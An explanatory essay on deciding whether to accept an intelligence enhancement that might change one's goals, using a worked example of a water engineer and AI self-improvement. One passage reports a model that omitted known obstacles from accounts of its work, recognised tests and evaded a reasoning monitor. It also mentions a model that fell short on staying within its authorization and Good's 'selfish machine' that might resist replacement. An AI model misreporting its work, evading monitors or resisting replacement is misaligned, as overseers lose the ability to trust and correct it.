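# Deciding whether to trust an enhanced version of oneself

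## The decision and why precedent helps so little

A self-modification is a change that an agent makes or approves to how it thinks or what it wants. The agent may be a person considering a drug or a brain implant, or a computer program with permission to edit its own code. An enhancement is a self-modification meant to make the agent reason, learn or plan better. The successor is the agent that exists after the change, either the same individual altered or a new system that the old one built. The decision whether to go ahead is unusual because the agent must use its present abilities to judge a successor more intelligent than anything anyone has observed.

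*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, treats altering oneself and building a successor as one problem. Such an agent's future self is part of its environment, and its present actions shape that self as they shape any other part. Keeping its own goals stable is therefore much like building another agent that shares them. This is hard for two reasons. The agent may be unable to write down exactly what it wants, so it cannot give a successor a complete specification. And a successor is only worth having if it acts with some independence, learns things the agent never knew and uses skills the agent lacks, so the agent would gain nothing by dictating every step in advance.

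### What the agent has to forecast

Before accepting an enhancement, the agent needs to predict its successor's behaviour, goals, and judgements about what is true or good. Predicting one of these correctly does not guarantee predicting the others correctly. For example, Mara is a water engineer who wants fewer people to fall ill from their drinking water, and a clinic has offered her a treatment that would greatly improve her reasoning.

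Mara could be right about her successor's goals and judgements but wrong about its behaviour. For example, the enhanced Mara might still want safe water and know how to get it, but the treatment might leave her so restless that she abandons each project halfway. The prediction could also be wrong in a good way, if the enhanced Mara reaches the old goal by a route the old Mara would never have thought of.

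Mara's forecast could be wrong only about the new Mara's goals. The new Mara turns up for work and gives sound advice, as expected, but now does it for the prestige, and nobody notices until seeking prestige conflicts with keeping the water clean. Or the forecast could be wrong only about her judgements. She is as devoted and diligent as before, but she believes an elegant, false theory that some cheap additive is harmless. It is also possible that the new judgement is correct, but that the old Mara, unable to follow the argument, would have counted it as an error.

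*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formally draws part of this distinction by separating changes to an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, from changes to its utility function, its rule for scoring outcomes. Most consequences are similar, but certain pitfalls appear only when the utility function changes. That is one reason to forecast goals separately.

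### Mara's choice

The standard tool for decisions under uncertainty is expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own values. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the option with the highest total.

Mara's numbers are these. Staying as she is is worth 60. Enhancement with her goals intact is worth 100, and enhancement with her goals altered is worth 0. She assigns all three by her present lights, meaning the values she has before the treatment. Call the probability that her goals survive *p*. Then:

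- expected utility of staying = 60
- expected utility of enhancement = 100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 100*p*

The two are equal when 100*p* = 60, so the break-even probability is 0.6. She should accept the treatment at *p* = 0.7, where it is worth 70, and refuse it at *p* = 0.5, where it is worth 50. In general, the break-even probability is (stay − bad) ÷ (good − bad), where "good" and "bad" are the utilities of the two enhanced outcomes. Only the relative spacing of the utilities matters. If Mara doubled all three and added 10, giving 130, 210 and 10, the break-even probability would still be 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6.

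The formula also shows where she could fool herself. If a successor with altered goals would work against what she now cares about, so that the bad outcome is worth −100, the break-even probability rises to 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8. If a salesman persuades her that the good outcome is worth 1,000, it falls to 0.06, and almost any offer would seem worth accepting. The figure of 100 also assumes that the rest of the treatment works. Under the stricter assumption that any failure leaves her with 0, she might put the chance that her goals survive at 0.9, the chance that her judgement is sound if they do at 0.8, and the chance that her behaviour matches if both hold at 0.8. Each number sounds comfortable, but their product is 0.576, just short of the 0.6 she needs.

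Mara scores the outcome by what she wants now, so altered goals get a value of 0 even if the successor would be delighted with them. Whether she should use her present values to judge a change that would replace them is a dispute about preference change, which needs its own treatment.

A program can face the same choice. Imagine one that schedules blood deliveries for a group of hospitals. Its utility function scores possible schedules, and its planner searches for ones with high scores. Engineers offer the program a new planner that looks much further ahead, and they give it the authority to decline. If its present utility function assigns the same three values, the break-even point is again 0.6. The new planner would leave the utility function untouched, but it could still change the program's goal in practice. If it gains its speed by replacing the full score with a quick estimate, the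 successor will pursue the estimate wherever the two disagree.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several simple existing systems that resemble this program: STOP improves an optimisation procedure, DGM keeps an archive of coding agents, and Gödel Agent alters its own logic through changes that a language model writes. These systems run changed code and use the results as feedback because proofs that a change is useful are unavailable. The program has advantages that Mara lacks, since its engineers can copy it, try the new planner on the copy and restore the old one. Its position is worse if the rewrite changes the machinery that selects later rewrites, because guarantees established for the old machinery then need checking again, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out.

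### The nearest precedents

For an ordinary operation, Mara would ask about earlier patients. If the concerns of thirty-five out of forty had stayed the same, she could be almost certain that *p* exceeds 0.6. Here she has no earlier patients to ask about, so she has to rely on cases that resemble hers.

Growing up is the most familiar precedent. It greatly increases a person's ability to reason, the child cannot foresee the result, and most adults are glad of it. Judged by a seven-year-old's values, though, the outcome is doubtful, because the adult has dropped much of what the child cared about. This is evidence against goals surviving a large gain in intelligence. Growing up also differs from Mara's case because the child never chose it, and because everybody had seen adults and knew roughly where the process would end.

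Education is a closer precedent in that people choose it to think better. They can also question graduates beforehand, and drop out if they dislike what is happening to them. But students learn to think in ways their teachers already do, and a course of study mostly adds to what they know, whereas Mara's treatment would alter the brain that does the learning.

Religious conversion is relevant because it can quickly replace a person's goals and judgements of what is good, although it doesn't improve their reasoning ability. The convert typically approves of the change, even though their earlier self might have been appalled. This limits what Mara could learn even from people who had taken the treatment. Suppose 95 in 100 of them would say they were satisfied whether or not their goals had survived. Learning that someone was satisfied would then give Mara no reason to change her estimate of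 the probability that their goals had survived.

Damage to the frontal lobes can alter self-control and concern for others while leaving memory and measured intelligence largely intact. This is evidence that a physical change can affect character and ability separately, and an enhancement treatment might do the same. But an injury is neither designed nor an improvement, so it shows that a harmful change in character is possible and gives little indication of how likely one is when competent people are trying to avoid it.

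Founding an institution is a limited precedent for building a successor. *Embedded Agency* offers royal succession and the design of organisations as human analogies. A founder wants a body that will pursue a purpose with skills he lacks and keep to that purpose over time, and the institution may well outlast and outperform him. But its trustees are still human, so he can predict a good deal about them by imagining what he would do in their place. Mara can't use this method to predict a mind that reasons much better than hers.

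The closest precedent is the training of a new AI model. A developer trains a more capable model, compares it with the existing one and decides whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company found that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its own work.

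That is a measured comparison of predecessor and successor, which no human precedent supplies. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. If a model is better than its predecessor at spotting tests, a similar score is weaker evidence.

The other gap is that people, not the old model, decide whether to accept the new one, although older models increasingly help build their successors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the developer Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional). METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. The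 figure is hard to check from outside because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, as *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes.

The human cases are all weak precedents because everyone in them ended up within the range of minds that people already knew. *Embedded Agency* calls the general hazard extremal Goodhart. A measure can track what one wants throughout the ordinary range but stop doing so once strong optimisation pushes past it, often with no sign of trouble in the earlier data. The pattern that people who learn to reason better stay decent might fail in this way. The precedents do rule out the claims that goals always survive and that they never do. But Mara could still argue for a 0.4 or a 0.8 probability that her goals would survive. The treatment is worth 40 at the lower probability and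 80 at the higher, compared with 60 for staying as she is.

### Good and Vinge

The question came out of early speculation about computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, records Alan Turing's view in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, described how this could happen. He wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings.

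Three years later, Good (1962) noted in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the machine would have its own decision to make, since a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This works only if the machine has no reason to regard its enlarged self as a stranger, and Mara is unsure on that point.

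The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought his own theory of the brain would partly explain how the first machine behaved. He asked of the later ones, which machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

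*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made that aside its main subject. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reported that his fellow science-fiction writers, trying to extrapolate carefully, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans run what-ifs in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds greater than ours would open a similar gap, beyond which "our models must be discarded".

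Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, a different kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run for a thousand years might never produce one human insight. If Mara's treatment merely speeds her up, her present self remains a fair model of her successor, but it is a much poorer model if the treatment rewires her.

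Vinge also considered the hopeful case, in which humans become their own successors. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who means to live indefinitely has to grow. But a mind that had grown enough might feel little fellowship with the one it started as. On that view, the 60 that Mara assigns to staying would not last forever either.

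None of this is proof. Vinge acknowledges that he is arguing by analogy, and he still predicts a fair amount about what lies beyond his wall, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. Predicted dates have held up poorly. In 1962, Good guessed 1978. Salvaggio still considers the intelligence explosion speculative. These doubts don't remove Mara's problem, because a single enhancement is enough to raise it. They also don't refute a narrower claim, now known as Vinge's principle, that an agent usually has to approve a more intelligent successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

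With so little precedent, she has to build up her estimate in stages. She can start by asking whether her gut feeling about the offer carries any information. Next, she has to predict what a more intelligent successor will do and whether it will keep her goals, and check how well such predictions hold up in experiments on modified AI systems. This helps her judge how far to defer to the successor, first on matters of fact and then on what is good. Only then can she choose, allowing for the chance that the treatment would change what she wants. Before going ahead, she may still demand a proof of safety or, if nobody can give one, good probabilities. And since one enhancement tends to lead to the offer of another, she will need a procedure for approving successive changes.

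## Checking whether intuition can be trusted

Suppose that before Mara works anything out, she feels mildly optimistic about the clinic's offer and would put the probability that her goals survive at 0.7. She needs only 0.6 to accept. But if her feeling carries no information about treatments like this one, she learns nothing by consulting it.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in essays of 2008 and 2009 that evolved intuition is a poor guide to changing a mind. The argument has four premises, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

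1. People predict one another largely by imagining what they would think, want or do in the other person's place.
2. This works because human brains share nearly the same design. Our ancestors never dealt with a mind more intelligent than a human one.
3. None of those ancestors had to decide whether to redesign a mind, so natural selection never favoured people who decided it well.
4. An ability that proved itself over one range of cases is not generally reliable outside that range.

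If all four hold, Mara's feeling is weak evidence at best, whether it is dread or optimism. The argument therefore does not show that enhancement is dangerous.

The premise about imagining oneself in another's place is only partly true. People also predict others by rules they have learned, such as that a certain colleague always underestimates costs, and hunters predicted animals that think very differently from them. But those animals were less intelligent than the hunters, who could watch their habits for years. The argument depends mostly on the premise about range, which has exceptions. Yudkowsky grants that evolution sometimes finds a simple solution that also works on new problems. For example, brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers can do quantum mechanics, although physicists developed it through calculation and experiment, often against their intuitions.

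In January 2009 Yudkowsky similarly argued that an apparent improvement to one part of the brain may upset the rest, because each part evolved to work with the others as they are. His example is Williams syndrome, in which people lack a short stretch of chromosome 7. They find simple puzzles about shapes very hard, yet they are talkative and, as children, show little of the usual fear of strangers. One explanation is that the back of the brain is smaller while the frontal lobes keep their normal size, so signals from the frontal lobes, including social ones, outweigh the others. If that is right, a shift in the balance between parts of the brain changes character as well as ability. Alternatively, people with the syndrome might talk well because talking is what they can practise, though practice would not explain their reduced fear of strangers.

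The evolution of human intelligence may itself have had a harmful side effect of this kind. Scientific American's *Schizophrenia May Be the Price We Pay for a Big Brain* describes genetic research suggesting that psychosis is one, and notes that most experts do not think psychosis typically occurs in other species. However, people often recover a good deal of function after brain damage, so the brain tolerates some disturbances.

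Yudkowsky (2009), in *Changing Emotions*, considered what it would take for a man to become a female version of himself. The wish is easy to state, but the brain has no single setting for sex. A new body alone would require new motor skills and a new map of the body in the brain. Changing the rest of the brain to match would mean rearranging it on a huge scale. To do that gradually, someone would have to design intermediate stages that worked, since evolution produced only the two endpoints. Even old memories would be a problem, because they are records of activity in circuits that would no longer exist in the same form. Mara's hope of being "the same but cleverer" is just as easy to state, which may be part of why the change feels simple. Unlike the man in Yudkowsky's example, she also has no existing, well-functioning kind of mind to aim for.

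A reader who had transitioned from man to woman objected, in the comments on *Changing Emotions*, that it assumed gendered behaviour is fixed in the brain at birth. In her experience, gender identity worked like any other social identity, and changing it was like changing one's religion. Her case suggests that outsiders' intuitions can exaggerate how much of a person a change would destroy, though it doesn't refute the engineering point in *Changing Emotions*, because her brain had not been rebuilt.

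### Regularity and feedback

Mara can also check her intuition without settling any question about evolution. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when a professional's hunches deserve trust. They had expected to disagree, because Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. But they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to supply valid cues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

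Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, even though they could not at first explain how. Stock traders don't meet the regularity condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved it.

Mara clearly fails the condition of practice, since she has no earlier patients to learn from. Nobody knows whether she fails the condition of regularity. Some measurable feature of a brain might predict whether its goals survive, but no one has had the chance to find out. The usual substitute for unskilled intuition is a statistical formula, but she can't use one either, because building one requires a body of similar cases.

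Even if cases do accumulate, the feedback may mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe "wicked" environments, in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients and confirmed his predictions. Self-modification could teach the wrong lesson for a different reason. Like a religious convert, the enhanced Mara might be satisfied even if her goals had changed. The clinic's staff would then take her satisfaction as a sign of success and become more confident in hunches that were wrong.

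The strength of a feeling doesn't show whether it is right, either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure which candidates would make good officers, and he stayed sure after statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people have no inner sign that distinguishes sound intuitions from unsound ones. People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Mara might try to judge whether her goals would survive and instead judge whether she likes the doctor. She may well be a good judge of people, but she learned that skill with people whose brains were unaltered.

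One remedy that Kahneman and Klein recommend, Klein's premortem, needs no past cases. A team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Mara could do this with her friends. One friend might write that the new Mara grew bored with water, and another that she stopped listening to people who think more slowly. The exercise doesn't give her probabilities, but it identifies specific dangers she can ask the clinic about.

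### How well people foresee their own changes

Psychologists have tested how well people predict changes in themselves, a skill close to the one Mara needs. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire, then filled it in again either as they would have done ten years earlier or as they expected to do ten years later. The psychologists compared the change that people of a given age predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered. Predicted change was smaller than remembered change throughout the age range, with a modest regression coefficient of −0.14. The coefficient was −0.46 in a study of 2,717 people's core values and −0.19 in a study of 7,130 people's preferences, such as their favourite food and best friend.

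This mistake may cost people money. In a smaller study of 170 people, some said what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. The first group's average was $129 and the second group's was $80.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the comparison depends on memory, since people might predict their future selves well but exaggerate how much they used to differ. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly checked for this using a separate survey, in which 3,808 adults took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the two tests agreed at 0.52. In the psychologists' own sample, the figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, so the memories looked more accurate than the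 forecasts. But the two samples had taken different tests, and most of the psychologists' participants were women recruited through a television show's website.

There is also a statistical difficulty, because someone who expects to change a lot but has no idea in which direction may sensibly give her present score as her best guess. The researchers tried to get round this by asking 1,163 people directly how much they would change "as a person", and the gap remained. Mara should still bear in mind that she could be very likely to change even if she can't think of any particular way she would.

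A later dispute was about how well people predict changes in their life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019) used a survey that had followed the same Americans over decades and concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that this result came from averaging. If one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average stays the same although both have changed. When they measured each person's change separately, using data from 3,909 people, they found that people underestimated how much their satisfaction would change. The exception was people over 75, who seemed to expect too much change, although there were few of them.

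*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students underestimated how much they would change by a fairly large 0.72 standard deviations. Part of this gap may be noise, because people who answer a questionnaire twice give slightly different answers even if nothing about them has changed, and the difference counts as actual change. The one measure that did not fit the general pattern was a ten-item personality test, whose scores were steadier over two weeks than those of the five-item version (a correlation of 0.92 against 0.80). The same noise could inflate the change that Quoidbach and colleagues found in individuals.

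For Mara, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. Molouki and colleagues found that the students expected, on average, 0.22 standard deviations more improvement than they got, mainly because they left out the possibility of getting worse. Students whose personality scores fell over the year, by about 12 points out of 100, had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Grouping students by outcome exaggerates such errors, so the average across all students is a safer figure.

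People misjudge their later feelings in a similar way. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin proposed that a person's forecast of her future tastes lies somewhere between those tastes and her present ones:

predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × present value

Here α runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for someone who assumes that her tastes will not change. Suppose Mara now values an evening with her old friends at 80, and after the treatment she would value it at 20. With α at 0.5, she predicts 50. She correctly expects to enjoy their company less, but predicts only half of the drop. In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to eat a week later, at an hour when they would be hungry. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten.

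Intuitions about enhancement itself have received less study. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies on whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than traits such as memory. The difference disappeared when an advertisement said the drug would enable the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it. Since the wording of an advertisement doesn't change a drug's risks, reluctance that depends on the wording is weak evidence of danger, though it could be sensible if fundamental traits are more closely tied to a person's goals. Mara may not feel this reluctance at all, because better reasoning sounds more like a better memory than a new personality.

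These figures don't apply directly to Mara's choice, because the forecasting experiments concerned ordinary change, which is mostly slow and which nobody designed. They do show that people misjudge change even with decades of their own past to learn from, so she has little reason to expect a better forecast of something unprecedented. It is less certain that she would err in the same direction. People overlook gradual change partly because nothing draws attention to it, whereas a brain treatment is dramatic, and someone frightened of it might expect too much change. The findings support a wider range around her 0.7 and some suspicion of any forecast in which everything gets better, but they don't justify subtracting a fixed amount.

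### The reversal test

Suppose the premortem leaves Mara uneasy and she now wants to refuse. Her unease may reflect a real danger, or it may be status quo bias, a preference for the present state merely because it is familiar or already in place. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to find out in *The Reversal Test* (2006). As evidence of this bias, they cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with frequent cuts, chose among packages of reliability and price. About 60% of each group put their existing package first, and fewer than 6% preferred what the other group had.

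To apply the test, Mara first identifies her reasoning ability as the quantity the treatment would change. She believes that raising it would be bad overall, and that lowering it by a similar amount would be bad too. This implies that her present ability, out of all the levels she might have had, is about the best one for her. That could be true, but it would be a surprising coincidence, so she should look for an explanation and suspect bias if she can't find one.

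Some explanations are legitimate. Mara's ability might be finely adjusted to the rest of her life, or the change itself might be difficult or risky. Her explanation is the risk that the treatment will alter her goals. The test is still useful because it turns her vague reluctance into a claim about *p* that she can investigate.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Suppose a contaminant in the town's water is about to dull Mara's reasoning, and the clinic's treatment would exactly cancel the damage. She takes it. Years later the contaminant clears, and her reasoning will rise well above its old level unless she has the treatment undone. If she would rather keep it, Bostrom and Ord think there is a strong presumption that the enhancement would have been good even without the contaminant.

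Mara could make both of those choices and still be right to refuse the original offer. Say that life with dulled reasoning is worth 30 to her, and that *p* is 0.55:

- During the contamination, the treatment gives her a 0.55 chance of a life worth 60. That comes to 33, which beats 30, so she accepts.
- After the water clears, if her goals have survived, keeping the treatment is worth 100 and undoing it 60, so she keeps it.
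- The original offer is worth 0.55 × 100 = 55, and staying as she is is worth 60, so she refuses.

By the time she chooses to keep the treatment, she has already taken the risk that worried her. Her answers show that she doesn't object to being cleverer, but not that becoming cleverer is worth the risk.

Another critic, Jacob Nebel, argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that it can be rational to favour valuable things that already exist. Most parents would not exchange their child for a more gifted one, and few people would call that a bias. If Mara feels this way about her present self, she can include that attachment in the 60 she assigns to staying, as long as she does not count it again when she estimates *p*. The test can also expose only an unreasonable attachment to the present, so it would not have caught her original optimism if that had been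 wishful thinking.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) offers a check that is better at restraining enthusiasm for enhancement. Evolution has been adjusting the human body for a very long time, so anyone who proposes to improve it should be able to explain why people have not already evolved that way. Bostrom and Sandberg call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and describe three kinds of good answer.

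The trade-offs may have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but is a minor one in a town with supermarkets. Or evolution may have favoured traits that lead to more descendants over traits that serve what people value, such as the clean water Mara cares about. Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement, because it works by small steps that must each be beneficial, or because there has not been enough time.

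Mara should therefore ask the clinic how the treatment works. If the doctor says that it makes certain brain cells consume more energy, she can answer the challenge by pointing out that energy is now plentiful, and go on to the next question. But suppose he says that it raises the level of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger involved in memory. The brain already makes acetylcholine and could presumably have evolved to make more. Unless the doctor can explain why it did not, she should suspect a drawback, such as using up a limited capacity or losing the ability to forget what is unimportant.

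One objection is that the challenge is too easy to meet. Almost any enhancement uses more energy, and a salesman can always make up a story about life in the Stone Age. Mara can guard against this by asking for evidence that the cost in question really kept the enhancement from evolving. The opposite objection is that evolution leaves many improvements unmade for no interesting reason, so the lack of an answer is only weak evidence of a hidden cost. The challenge is still useful despite both objections if she treats it as a rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom and Sandberg offer it.

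A more serious limitation in Mara's case is that she learns little about her goals from a good answer. If natural selection never favoured a concern for strangers' drinking water, she has no reason to think it made this concern robust to changes elsewhere in the brain. The challenge applies only by analogy to the program that schedules blood deliveries. The program could ask why its engineers had not installed the new planner before, and a good answer would be that computing had recently become cheaper.

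### The case for intuition

All of this is a reason to doubt Mara's intuition about what will happen, but she has better grounds for using it to judge what matters to her. She arrived at her 60, 100 and 0 by imagining each outcome and noticing how much she minded, rather than by applying a theory. No explicit theory captures everything that people care about, so if she ignored every feeling she could not defend, she would probably leave out some of her own values. Still, she may be unable to judge the value of some experiences before she has had them.

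Researchers traced the neonatal nurses' unexplained feelings to specific cues by going through particular cases with them in detail. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Mara can examine her unease in a similar way by changing one feature of the offer at a time. If her unease disappears when she imagines that the treatment is reversible, it was probably about risk. If it persists even when she imagines a guarantee that her goals would survive, she may value something that her three numbers leave out, such as having earned her abilities, and she should revise the numbers. Blood tests could show whether the nurses were right, but nothing comparable will confirm Mara's account of her unease.

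Many people also handle large changes in themselves well without any formal method, such as when they emigrate, become parents, give up drinking or leave a religion. Researchers who want a proof of safety doubt that ordinary reasoning is good enough for self-modification, but these cases are some evidence in its favor. Much of the success probably depends on the changes being slow enough for friends to help. They usually take months or years, and friends notice problems and point them out while the person can still understand the complaint. Mara therefore has more reason to trust herself with a small first dose, among people who know her well, than with the whole treatment at once.

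## Predicting what a more intelligent successor will do

Since her intuition is so little help, Mara might try to predict in detail what the enhanced Mara would do, such as which wells she would close first. Vernor Vinge once attempted something similar in a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of the rejection. Campbell was right that the details can't be predicted, but Mara can still predict a good deal about what her enhanced self would do.

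### Why she can't predict the exact choices

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. Suppose Mara could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. She could then play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves she predicted. If Deep Blue is better than she is, it must make some moves that she can't predict. Similarly, if she already knew what the new Mara would choose in every situation, she could choose it herself, and the treatment would not improve her choices.

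Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. Someone who could do so could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. A person could still predict many of the decisions. Even a beginner can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. Mara would mostly mispredict the new Mara in cases where the new Mara chooses better than she would, and those cases are the reason for having the treatment.

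The principle doesn't apply to very simple problems. Two competent players of noughts and crosses both know the best replies, so neither can surprise the other with a better one. If the program that schedules blood deliveries has only three deliveries to arrange, its old and new planners will both find the best route.

A reader of Arbital's entry objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. That is true given enough time, but it amounts to running Deep Blue very slowly. The principle is about what an agent can predict with its own abilities in the time it has. The scheduling program's engineers can do something similar in practice by running the new planner on a copy to see what it does with yesterday's orders, but they can't do this for every possible day. If 30 hospitals can each order or not order any of 8 blood types, there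 are 2^240 possible lists of orders, more than 10^72.

### Predicting the outcome instead

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them. It searched possible continuations of the game and chose those that led to positions it scored as better for its side. They could therefore be confident that its moves would steer the game towards a win. As such a program improves, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

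Uncertainty about what a more intelligent agent will do differs from uncertainty about something random. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and Mara, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% probability. Arbital describes a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because her forecast of the result depends on how each program chooses its moves, which her probabilities don't describe.

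Mara also has reason to interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program made it. If RandomBlue makes a move that she thought unlikely because it looked bad, the move is probably a mistake. If Deep Blue makes the same move, its search must have rated the move above all others, so it has probably found something she missed. For the same reason, Mara could treat a strange decision by the new Mara as good news, but only if she is right about what the new Mara wants.

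Some predictions don't require knowing the successor's goal. If people found an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved fluids and electricity efficiently without knowing what it was for. Similarly, Mara can expect the new Mara to want good data, a budget and influential friends. But a new Mara who cared only about prestige would want these too, so seeing her acquire them shouldn't reassure Mara much. The laws of nature also rule some things out no matter how intelligent the new Mara becomes, so any arsenic she takes out of the water will have to go somewhere.

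### Putting a number on the forecast

Knowing that an agent is trying to win isn't enough to predict that it will. Deep Blue was also trying to win in 1996, when Kasparov beat it 4–2, as a reader's comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes. A forecast of the result also needs a measure of strength. Chess players use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which a player's rating rises when she scores better than expected and falls when she scores worse. If her rating is *d* points above her opponent's, then:

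expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's to 0.76. If a player leads by 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so her expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games she should score about 91 points, perhaps from 82 wins and 18 draws, but the calculation doesn't predict which moves she will make.

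The forecast works because both players are known to want to win, fixed rules limit their moves, and their ratings summarise past results against opponents of known strength. The scheduling program can come fairly close to these conditions. It can read its own utility function, it works with a limited number of vans, and its engineers can test the new planner on last year's orders. Mara is much worse off, because she has never written her goal down exactly, her work has no fixed list of allowed actions, and nobody has had the treatment.

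### Reasoning about every action at once

Vingean reflection is reasoning about a mind, possibly one's own, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think of, but she expects her thoughts to be attempts to win. If she expected them to be attempts to lose, she would stop thinking and move.

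In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an artificial agent has to reason about its successors in abstract terms, and that the usual framework of expected utility doesn't capture this kind of reasoning. Their earlier research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), explains the difficulty. A standard way to evaluate a plan is to start from the last decision and work backwards, checking what each later decision-maker would do. Vinge's principle rules this out when the later decision-maker is a more intelligent successor.

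Mara avoided this problem in her calculation by grouping everything the new Mara might do into two outcomes, worth 100 and 0. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* defends this kind of shortcut. It argues that the expected value of building a successor is just another empirical quantity, and that an agent that estimates as well as humans do will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it. This is a good reply if the agent has relevant cases to estimate from. Without such cases, the shortcut doesn't help Mara decide what probability to put on each outcome.

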